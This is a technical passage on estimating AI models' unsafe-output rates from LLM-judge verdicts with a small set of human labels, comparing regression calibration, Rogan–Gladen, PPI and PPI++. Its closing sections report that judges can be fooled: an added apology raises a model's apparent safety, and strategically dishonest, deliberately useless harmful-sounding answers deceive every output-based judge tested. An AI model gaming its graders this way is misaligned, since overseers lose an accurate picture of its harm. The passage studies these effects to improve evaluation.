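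The human labels set the level of the estimate. The judge's verdicts are used only to correct for too many flagged outputs in this sample, and the slope determines the size of the correction. In a random sample, the gap between the two judge means shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows, so the estimate approaches the true unsafe rate whatever the slope is. If the judge's verdicts were random, the slope would be near zero and the estimate would stay near 11.0%. Reversing all of the judge's verdicts would change the slope to −0.4875 and the gap to +2 points, but the estimate would still be 10.0%.

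In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations and found 61.1% acceptable. Estimates of that share from 33 judge set-ups ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Calibration against the workers' ratings reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 percentage points, but a constant fitted to the same ratings, with no judge, did about as well. A small bias after calibration is therefore not evidence that the judge is good. A good judge narrows the interval, but here the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

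Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the generalised regression estimator (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). PPI++, a recent version of prediction-powered inference, also has this form. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) prove that the difference between PPI++ and linear calibration shrinks faster than the standard error, so it is negligible in large samples.

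In small samples the slope is uncertain. Estimating it from the same labels that set the level introduces a slight bias, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a survey-sampling textbook's statement that nobody can calculate the estimator's exact variance. With few labels, an uninformative judge can make the estimate worse than the plain average of the human labels, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. At 300 labels the added error should be small for a single score, but it grows with each covariate.

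### Judges that return a score

Many judges return a number, such as a probability or a harm rating from 1 to 5. Turning that number into a safe or unsafe verdict discards information that regression calibration can use. For example, half of Model A's flagged outputs are unsafe, but the share might be 80% among those the judge gave a probability near 1 and 20% among those just above the threshold.

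The regression should predict the event that the evaluator reports. If the policy counts a harm rating of 4 or more as unsafe, the gold label is 1 for those ratings and 0 for the rest. Predicting the average human rating and applying the cut-off afterwards does not work, because predicted averages bunch in the middle of the scale. When Lyu and Thompson did this, the share of acceptable answers was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Rounding the predicted probabilities causes the same problem. Model A's score goes back to 18% if probabilities of 0.50 and above count as unsafe, and falls to zero if only those above 0.50 count.

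The choice of curve depends mostly on the number of labels. A straight line has two parameters. It can predict a probability below 0 or above 1 for an individual output, but this doesn't harm the average. Logistic regression also has two parameters, and it keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Engineers call it Platt scaling when they apply it to a model's scores.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an unsafe output never falls as the score rises. If 2 of 50 labelled outputs with a score of 3 are unsafe but only 1 of 50 with a score of 4, it pools the two groups and gives both a probability of 3/100. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied isotonic regression to three models that graded AI-written diagnoses, including for patient safety, with about 300 expert-panel scores as the reference. The average gap between judges and experts disappeared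 after calibration. Isotonic regression always removes that gap on the data used to fit it, so the result doesn't show how well the calibration would work on new diagnoses.

Hierarchical Bayesian calibration fits a line for each of several groups, such as policy areas, and pulls the lines toward a common average. The pull is strongest where labels are scarce, so the line for an area with five labels depends mostly on data from the other areas. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggests also using the fitted slope as a warning signal. If much of the slope's posterior probability lies below about 0.3, the judge's scores barely track the reference, and the evaluator should fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores.

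Morandi compared a Bayesian line with a flexible neural network on 1,700 answers with quality scores from 1 to 5. The uncorrected judge was about 0.7 points too strict. These were the results on 200 held-out answers:

| Calibrator | Labels | Error in the mean | Average error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 |
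| Neural network | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 |

Morandi recommends the line for about 100 labels and the network for 1,000 or more. For a safety score, the error in the mean matters most, and the network did no better than the line on that error even with 1,500 labels. The difference between the two at 100 labels is no larger than the line's own variation across 50 repeated runs, and Morandi ran the network only once per setting. The experiment also favoured the network, because Morandi built an artificial judge with a bend that no straight line can fit. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the experiment used no human labels.

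van der Laan and van der Laan found similarly small differences between curves. In a simulation with 400 labels and a badly distorted score, a line, a smooth curve and isotonic regression had typical errors of 1.64 to 1.66 percentage points. They also tested reward models, which score answers for use in training, on two public benchmarks. These scores can be on any scale, and with a slope fixed at 1 they were disastrous. At 100 labels, the mean squared error was 0.495 on one benchmark, against 0.0014 for the human labels alone. A fitted line brought it to 2.4% below the labels-only figure, and to 9.8% below on the other benchmark. Getting the scale right was most of the gain.

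Emmenegger and colleagues prove that in large samples, shifting and rescaling the judge's scores in advance gains nothing over PPI++. Any further gain has to come from fitting a curve, which can help when the relationship between the judge's scores and human labels isn't a straight line. However, a curve that always rises can't change the ranking of the outputs. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 calibration methods and found that 14 significantly reduced the raw judge's error, but the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

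### Few unsafe labels and the residual correction

Covariates can make the predictions more accurate. Judges often favour long answers regardless of quality, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that adding response length to the calibration improved the ranking of the systems it compared. A safety evaluator might add the language, the policy area or the type of attack. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends including all important covariates while guarding against overfitting, but it is hard to do both for safety scores. Model A's 300 labels contain about 30 unsafe outputs and three misses. With 16 policy areas, most areas would have no misses, and a regression with a separate term for each area would predict that the judge never misses anything in those areas.

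A badly fitted curve can bias the average, but the evaluator can remove most of that bias with the labels already in hand. The residual of a labelled output is its gold label minus its predicted probability. The corrected estimate is

average prediction over all outputs + average residual over labelled outputs.

Suppose a badly tuned model predicts 0.70 for flagged outputs and 0.05 for passed ones. The judge flagged 18% of the run, so the model's average prediction there is 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.82 × 0.05 = 16.7%. In the labelled sample, the judge flagged 20%, so the average prediction is 18.0%, but only 11.0% of the sample's outputs are unsafe. The average residual is 11.0 − 18.0 = −7.0 points, and adding it to 16.7% gives a corrected estimate of 9.7%. If outputs had unequal probabilities of being selected for labelling, the evaluator weights the residuals, which gives the same corrected values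 as design-based supervised learning.

Straight-line fits, ordinary logistic regression and isotonic regression don't need this extra step, because fitting them already makes the labelled residuals average zero. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that with these methods the plain average of the predictions equals the residual-corrected estimate. This is no longer guaranteed if the evaluator penalises large coefficients, uses a random forest or neural network, or pulls the groups together as in the hierarchical model. In those cases the evaluator should always add the average residual.

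The correction can miss errors when a flexible model overfits its training labels. A model that memorised all 300 gold labels would have residuals of zero, even if it predicted the other 9,700 outputs poorly. Cross-fitting avoids this. The evaluator splits the labelled outputs into, for example, five groups, fits the model on four, calculates residuals on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been held out. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) uses cross-fitting so that any machine-learning model can serve as the calibrator without adding bias.

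With very few labels, even isotonic regression overfits. In simulations with 20 labels, van der Laan and van der Laan found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Holding out one label at a time raised this to between 91% and 93%, but widened the intervals and increased the typical error. Holding out labels made the isotonic estimate more accurate in only one of 14 combinations of sample size and distortion. With only a few dozen unsafe labels, a line or a logistic curve with at most one or two covariates is probably the better choice.

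### What the single-model correction assumes

| Condition | Needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every output had a known, non-zero chance of selection | Yes | Otherwise the labelled outputs may not resemble the rest |
| The gold labels apply the policy correctly | Yes | The estimate reproduces whatever the labellers decide |
| The judge scored labelled and unlabelled outputs in the same way | Yes | The fitted relationship has to hold for both |
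| The labelled residuals average zero, or the evaluator adds their average | Yes | This removes the bias of a badly fitted curve |
| The sample contains enough unsafe outputs | For the interval | Bootstrap and large-sample intervals are too narrow without them |
| The judge is accurate | No | A poor judge makes the interval wider |
| The curve has the right shape | No | The residuals correct the average |
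| The judge errs equally often on every topic and language | No | A random sample contains them in the same proportions as the run |
| The judge errs in the same way on other models | No | All the labels come from the model under test |
| Surrogacy | No | Nothing comes after the gold label in the analysis |

Evaluators can easily break the equal-scoring requirement by accident. If they use the 300 labelled outputs to improve the judge's prompt and then to calibrate it, the judge will be more accurate on those outputs than on the other 9,700. They need one set of labels for tuning the judge and another for correcting its score. A similar problem occurs if a provider updates a commercial judge model halfway through a run, unless the evaluators draw labels from both halves or regrade everything with one version.

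The list is shorter than the one epidemiologists use. According to the *Systematic review*, linear regression calibration in nutrition research requires a linear relationship between the two measurements and residuals with constant variance. Gold labels of 0 and 1 violate the variance condition, and judge scores often violate the linearity condition, but neither violation matters for the average of a random sample. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, explain why random sampling matters so much. In a random subsample of the study itself, true values, measurements and covariates have the same joint distribution as in the whole study, so a relationship fitted on the subsample also holds for the rest.

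The unequal error rates across topics don't bias the overall score, but they can bias scores for subsets of the outputs. Suppose Model A's judge misses far more harm in Hausa than in English. The corrected 10% is still right for the run's mix of languages, but applying the same two probabilities to the Hausa outputs alone would underestimate their rate of harm. Correcting the Hausa score requires gold labels on Hausa outputs.

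## Inverting the judge's error rates, prediction-powered inference, and how many labels each saves

Regression calibration estimates how likely an output is to be unsafe, given the judge's verdict. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead estimates how often the judge flags unsafe outputs and how often it flags safe ones, then solves for the unsafe rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the score. All three methods can use the same random sample of labels, but they are not equally precise. With 300 labelled outputs from Model A, both Rogan–Gladen and the original version of PPI are less precise than using the human labels alone.

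### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true unsafe rate. Solving for the true unsafe rate gives

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J.

With the true error rates of Model A's judge, the estimate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

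In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates. In the random sample of 300 outputs used for regression calibration, 33 outputs were unsafe and the judge flagged 30 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.909. It passed 237 of the 267 safe outputs, so its estimated specificity is 0.888, and J is 0.797. The judge flagged 1,740 (17.9%) of the 9,700 outputs without a gold label. The corrected rate is (0.1794 + 0.8876 − 1) / 0.7967 = 8.4%, whereas regression calibration gave 10.0% from the same labels.

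The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge flags 8% of a model's outputs and its estimated false-positive rate is 10%, the corrected rate is −2.5%. The usual fix is to report zero, but that zero means only that the judge raised no more flags than the expected number of false alarms. Negative estimates will be common with very safe models.

To find the variance, write θ for the true unsafe rate, p for the flagged rate and N for the number of outputs with a verdict but no gold label. The formula that Lee and colleagues use is then

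variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(safe labels) + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/(unsafe labels)] / J².

A typical sample of 300 from Model A has 270 safe outputs and 30 unsafe ones. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000015, 0.000270 and 0.000030, which sum to 0.000315. Dividing by 0.64 gives 0.000492, so the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the 95% interval is ±4.3 points. Most of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because nine outputs in ten are safe and a small error in the false-positive rate affects all of them.

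Dividing by J² makes the method fragile because it multiplies the variance by 1.6 when J is 0.8, by 6 when J is 0.4 and by 25 when J is 0.2. Fiedler estimated a J of only 0.09 for one judge grading a model's answers to biology questions, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw score, and recommends reporting J with an interval before trusting any correction.

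### Intervals and label allocation

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this variance. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class before calculating sensitivity and specificity, so that a judge that makes no mistakes on the labelled outputs isn't treated as perfect. They adjust the flagged rate in a similar way, shift the centre of the interval slightly, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. For the 300 labels above, the interval is 3.5% to 13.0%, compared with 7.2% to 12.8% from regression calibration.

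In simulations to test the interval, the judge accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, and there were 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%. The interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. An interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

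Lee and colleagues also propose choosing how many labels of each class to collect. The evaluator starts with a small pilot, for example ten safe and ten unsafe outputs, and estimates the judge's error rates from it. In the terms used here, the rule for the remaining labels is

safe labels / unsafe labels = (1/flagged rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate).

In their simulations, the allocation rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split. For Model A, the half-width would be 5.5 points with an equal split of 150 safe and 150 unsafe outputs, and 4.4 points with the rule's split of 246 safe and 54 unsafe. But a random sample of 300, with about 270 safe and 30 unsafe, gives 4.3. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, for which the flagged rate is close to the true rate, and Model A's judge isn't accurate enough for that. Finding 54 unsafe outputs would also mean labelling about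 540 random ones, since nobody knows an output's gold label before reading it. The rule is more useful when an evaluator can draw from a pool that people have already labelled, or can write test cases with known answers.

The paper underestimates how many labels are needed. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of the test answers, and the paper says that about 200 labels, 100 of each kind, bring the interval's full width below 0.1. With that judge's error rates, the corrected accuracy is exactly zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes its lower half. Even so, the paper's published code returns an interval from 0 to 0.13 with those 200 labels, and getting the width below 0.1 takes roughly 360. If the judge accepted half of the answers instead, the corrected accuracy would be about one third, and 200 labels would give a width of 0.21.

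The method removed bias on real data. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies to the same prompt. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest as the test set. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so a model with a win rate of 50% might have an interval from about 40% to 60%.

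A correction with intervals that wide can make a ranking worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of splits, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. The judge's bias had little effect on the order, and the correction added noise. When 40% of the votes went to calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, but scores corrected with 10% of the votes did so in 37% of splits.

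The correction extends to judges that give ratings. The evaluator replaces the two error rates with a table of the probability of each judge rating given each human rating, then inverts the table. In a simulation with six rating categories, 1,000 items and 200 labels, the judge rarely gave extreme ratings and put 312 items in a category that truly held 250. The corrected count was 265, but the correction raised the standard error from 2 to 12. A five-point harm scale would require estimating 20 separate probabilities, and the rarest and most harmful ratings would have the fewest labels.

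### PPI and PPI++

PPI does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It averages the judge's verdicts over the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between gold label and verdict on the labelled ones:

PPI estimate = judge mean on unlabelled outputs + average of (gold label − verdict) on labelled outputs.

In Model A's sample of 300 outputs, the judge flagged 60 and people found 33 unsafe, so the average difference between the human and judge labels is −27/300, or −9 points. The estimate is 17.9% − 9.0% = 8.9%. If the sample is random, the method is exactly unbiased even with a bad judge and few labels, because the judge's average error on the labelled outputs is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest.

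Being unbiased does not make it precise. A judge that makes many mistakes gives differences that vary more than the gold labels themselves, and then the evaluator would do better to average the gold labels and discard the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ to solve this:

PPI++ estimate = labelled mean + λ × (judge mean on unlabelled outputs − judge mean on labelled outputs).

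A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. With n labelled and N unlabelled outputs, the weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance of gold label and verdict / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the verdict].

For Model A, the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J = 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072, and the variance of the verdict is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. With 300 labelled and 9,700 unlabelled outputs, the best weight is 0.072 / (1.031 × 0.1476) = 0.47. This is the slope from linear regression calibration, 0.49, reduced slightly because the judge's mean now excludes the labelled outputs. Both methods therefore give the same estimate, 10.0%.

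In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the weight mattered when unlabelled data was scarce. When they estimated the share of spiral galaxies among 1.4 million images with a very accurate classifier, PPI and PPI++ were practically indistinguishable. For deforestation in the Amazon, they had only 1,596 satellite observations in total. As they labelled more of these, fewer were left with only the classifier's prediction, and the original PPI became worse than using the labels alone, while PPI++ did better than both.

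The PPI++ paper says its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but this holds only in large samples. *No Free Lunch* calculates the error added by estimating λ from the same few labels and finds that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between verdict and gold label is high enough. For normally distributed data, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels, which gives 0.24 at 20 labels and 0.06 at 300. Binary labels have no such simple formula. In an example with binary labels in *No Free Lunch*, no method was best across the plausible range of judge quality at 20 labels, but PPI++ was best across that range at 50.

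The usual intervals for PPI++ also tend to be too narrow, because they treat the estimated weight as known. Cross-fitting the weight is one way to correct this.

### Model A with 300 labels

In a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be written in the same form as PPI++. The labelled outputs obey the flagged-rate formula exactly when the error rates come from those same outputs, so subtracting one version of the formula from the other gives

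Rogan–Gladen estimate = labelled mean + (1/J) × (judge mean on unlabelled outputs − judge mean on labelled outputs).

The methods therefore differ only in the weight they give to the gap between the two judge means. In the sample, the labelled mean was 11.0% and the gap was 17.9% − 20.0%, or −2.1 points. Rogan–Gladen multiplies the gap by 1.26, PPI by 1 and PPI++ by 0.47. Adding each result to the labelled mean gives estimates of 8.4%, 8.9% and 10.0%.

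For any fixed weight w, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/n + w² × p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2w × θ(1 − θ)J/n.

With Model A's true rates and 300 labels, this becomes 0.000300 + 0.000507w² − 0.000480w. The square root gives the standard error, and 1.96 times that gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

| Method | Weight | Variance | 95% half-width (points) | Random labels needed without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
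| Labels alone | 0 | 0.000300 | 3.4 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 0.000492 | 4.3 | 183 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.000327 | 3.5 | 275 |
| PPI++ or regression calibration | 0.47 | 0.000186 | 2.7 | 483 |

The Rogan–Gladen variance matches the one calculated earlier from the three separate terms. The last column shows how many random labels would give the same precision without a judge. Using the judge with PPI++ is equivalent to adding 183 labels to the 300 that people provided, while using it with Rogan–Gladen is equivalent to discarding 117 of them.

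The variance falls until the weight reaches 0.47, then rises, and above 0.95 it is higher than with labels alone. Large weights overcorrect because half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Two extra percentage points of flagged outputs in the labelled sample correspond to only about one extra point of unsafe outputs, but PPI subtracts two points and Rogan–Gladen subtracts two and a half.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds for any judge better than chance. PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equal. The best weight is at most 1, PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1, so Rogan–Gladen overshoots the best weight by at least as much as PPI does.

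They also prove that no method can beat PPI++ in large samples when the verdict and gold label are both binary and the labels come from a random sample. Regression calibration does equally well in large samples, and so does maximum likelihood, which estimates the unsafe rate and both error rates together. When the judge gives a rating instead, a straight line may not fit the relationship between the rating and the gold label. In one of their simulations, the average qualities for three ratings were unevenly spaced, and estimating a separate average for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

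Their binary simulations used 2,000 outputs, between 20 and 200 human labels on average, and judges with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. When the two rates were equal, intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When both were 0.6, which makes J 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because small errors in the estimate of J change it a lot when J is near zero.

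The same pattern appeared in votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using two judges whose estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. They calibrated on 10% of the 414 to 494 votes for each pair. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval ruled out almost nothing. The ordinary formula for a proportion, applied to the same 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives a width of 0.23 to 0.26, so even PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from judges this weak.

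### The ceiling on label savings

With enough judge verdicts, the only uncertainty left comes from the part of the gold label that the verdict can't predict. If ρ is the correlation between the two, this is a share 1 − ρ² of the gold label's variance. A sample of n labels with a judge is then worth at most

n × 1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without one. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning studies: a judge with a ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed. They also show how to get ρ² from the error rates and the share of positives. With p again standing for the flagged rate, their inputs reduce to

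ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

For Model A this is 0.64 × 0.09 / 0.1476 = 0.39, so the ceiling is 1/0.61 = 1.64. The 483 labels in the table correspond to a factor of 1.61, slightly below the ceiling because the run has a finite number of unlabelled outputs (9,700). For a half-width of 2 points, an evaluator would need about 864 labels without the judge and about 545 with it.

The ceiling falls sharply when harm is rare. If the same judge grades a model with a true unsafe rate of 1%, it correctly flags 0.9% of all outputs and wrongly flags 9.9%, so p is 0.108. Then ρ² is 0.64 × 0.0099 / 0.0963 = 0.066, and the ceiling is 1.07. With the judge, 300 labels give at most the precision of about 321 labels without it.

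The judge's error rates have not changed, but only one flag in twelve is now correct, so a flag is weak evidence that an output is unsafe. The best weight for the judge drops from 0.47 to 0.08, and using a fixed weight widens the interval far more than it did for Model A. With 300 labels and an unsafe rate of 1%, the half-width is about 1.1 points for labels alone and for PPI++, but 3.5 for PPI and 4.3 for Rogan–Gladen. None of these symmetric intervals is reliable, because a sample of this size is expected to contain only three unsafe outputs, and about one sample in twenty would contain none.

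Better specificity raises the ceiling much more than better sensitivity:

| True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | ρ² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.73 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 5.2 |

When harm is rare, a judge that catches every unsafe output but flags a tenth of the safe ones saves almost no human labels. A judge that misses a tenth of the unsafe outputs but flags only one in a thousand safe ones could replace four in five labels. Developers who want a judge for measuring rare harm should therefore probably reduce false alarms first. The priority may be different for a filter that has to block harmful outputs, because every miss matters there.

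The ceiling applies only to random samples. At a true rate of 1%, labelling 150 flagged and 150 passed outputs and weighting each group by its share of all outputs would in theory reduce the half-width to about 0.7 points, the same as about 830 random labels would. But about 85% of such samples would contain no unsafe outputs that the judge had passed. Even with none among the 150 passed outputs, up to 2% of all passed outputs could be unsafe, which would add 1.8 points to the score.

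### Judges no better than the model they grade

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the same ceiling holds for every unbiased method that uses a random sample of gold labels and binary verdicts. They then ask how high that ceiling can be when the judge is no better than the model under test. Their setting includes safety benchmarks, where the model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe.

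By the theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score. The judge can then at best double the value of each label, however many outputs it grades.

In safety terms, the condition is that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces unsafe outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe and the judge is wrong on 1%. Its mistakes could all be false alarms, in which case it catches every unsafe output but half of its flags are wrong, or they could all be misses, in which case it catches none. Either way, its labels can't explain more than half of the variance in the gold labels.

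Model A meets the condition exactly, since 90% of its outputs are safe and the judge agrees with 90% of the gold labels. Its ceiling is 1.64, below the theorem's limit of 2. For a model that is safe 99% of the time, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with 99% or less of the gold labels. That will include most judges, even ones much more capable than the model they grade, because the condition depends on error rates and not general ability. As models become safer, a judge has to improve just to save the same share of labels.

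Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for judges that are better than the model. The limit is a factor of 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Savings above a factor of two are therefore possible when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. This may be true for some kinds of harm. For example, detecting a particular chemical synthesis is easier than deciding whether advice about drug use goes too far.

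A judge that often agrees with the gold labels may still save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, even if the judge is unbiased. For example, if 10% of Model A's outputs are unsafe, a judge that flags 10% of all outputs at random would report the correct unsafe rate and agree with the gold labels 82% of the time. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the gold labels, so they would be useless for correcting a sample.

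In their experiments, the ceilings were often well below two. They used leading models of 2024 to grade answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and calculated the largest saving each judge allowed. It exceeded a factor of two only when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts who compared chatbot replies, the largest saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to an answer, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, consistently increased the savings, but they stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. The theorem doesn't depend on the models' absolute ability, so the limit still applies to newer judges that grade equally good new models.

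### Whether a judge beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues tested whether current judges are accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. They assumed unlimited judge verdicts and the same number of human labels for both approaches. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 0.854, the correction never has the smaller variance, whatever the true rate. If both are 0.90, it has the smaller variance only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Model A's true rate of 10% is outside that range.

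They measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena votes that involved the model Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation at any true win rate, although the stronger ones came closer. They also tried four judges for estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough there but not on Chatbot Arena, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

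This is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it may appear, because the test covered only the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives the judge a weight of at least 1 even when a much smaller weight would be better. In a large sample, PPI++ with the same verdicts would have done at least as well as human labels alone. The gain might still have been small, since a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, grading a model with a 50% win rate, has a ρ² of 0.25 and therefore a ceiling of 1.33.

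### Choosing a method for one model

PPI++ and regression calibration are the best choices for a random sample of a few hundred of the model's own outputs. With a yes-or-no verdict they give essentially the same answer, so the evaluator can use whichever their software supports. Regression calibration is more convenient when the judge returns a score or the evaluator wants to add a covariate such as language. PPI++ is easier to explain, because it is the average human label plus a partial adjustment for how the judge scored the unlabeled outputs.

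The original PPI's one advantage is that it has no weight to estimate, which makes it reasonable when there are very few labels and the judge is known to be extremely accurate. As a rough check, the judge should make mistakes less often than the model produces unsafe outputs. Otherwise, PPI will usually be less precise than the labels alone.

The evaluator should report the human labels alone, with an exact binomial interval, when there are only 20 or 30 labels and the judge is untested, or when unsafe outputs are so rare that the sample might contain none. If 300 randomly sampled outputs are labeled and none is unsafe, that interval runs from 0 to about 1.2%. The judge's flags are still useful for finding harmful outputs to read, even when they can't make the estimate more precise.

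Rogan–Gladen is a poor choice when the labels come from a random sample of the model's own outputs, but it can use labels that the other methods can't. If the labelled set was built with chosen numbers of safe and unsafe outputs, or comes from a source with a different unsafe rate, the other methods would carry that set's unsafe rate into their estimates. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, provided that these are the same on the labelled outputs and the ones being scored.

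## How a judge's errors change with the model it grades

A judge usually sees only a prompt and an output, not the name of the model that wrote it. Its sensitivity and specificity can still differ between models, because models write differently and fail in different ways. Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe outputs that get straight to the point but only 55% of those that open with an apology. If one in eight of Model A's unsafe outputs opens with an apology, the judge's sensitivity for Model A is 0.90. For a model that apologises in half of its unsafe outputs, it is 0.75. If an attack made both models unsafe 80% of the time, and the judge wrongly flagged 10% of each model's safe outputs, it would flag 74% of Model A's outputs and 62% of the other model's.

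Evidence that a judge's errors change with the model it grades ranges from small experiments on wording to comparisons of millions of verdicts. In the most detailed study, judges decided whether coding agents had succeeded at their tasks, not whether their outputs were safe.

### Apologies and other wording

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, isolated the effect of wording by changing it while keeping the content the same. They collected 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 safety-related prompts and had 11 judges from five model families pick the safer answer in each pair.

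In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an added apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The full answer then followed, so the correct verdict was a tie. In another test, the two answers came from different models. The researchers added the apology to every answer from one model and measured how far that model's win rate moved. These are the results for seven of the judges, in percentage points:

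| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in the apologetic model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

A model could therefore gain up to 15 points in apparent safety from an opening sentence that didn't make its answer any less harmful. Command R's judgments shifted in the opposite direction, so replacing one judge with another could reverse the bias. Adding a fake source had a smaller effect, lowering a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points.

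Judges that agreed more often with human raters were not reliably less sensitive to wording. The researchers also tried majority-vote panels. The best had three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, but apologies still affected its verdicts.

These judges date from 2024, and they compared answers instead of labelling each one safe or unsafe, so the table does not give their sensitivity or specificity. The paired answers differed only in the apology, so the experiment does show that the apology caused the change in the judges' preferences. If a yes-or-no judge has the same bias, it will miss more harmful answers from models that apologise and then comply. Wording can also cause false alarms, as when Lin and colleagues' judge flagged clear refusals that went on to explain the danger.

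### Harmful-sounding answers that do not work

Some models respond to dangerous requests with answers that look compliant but contain subtle errors that make them harmless in practice. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that such answers fooled every output-based judge they tested. The tendency to give these answers varied unpredictably, even between models from the same family, and more capable models were better at making them convincing.

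Suppose a model gives usable harmful answers on 10% of prompts, as Model A does, but also gives harmful-sounding, useless answers on another 15%. If the judge flags 90% of the useless answers, it flags 30% of the model's outputs overall, compared with 18% for Model A. The judge's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.77, even though both models give usable harmful answers at the same rate.

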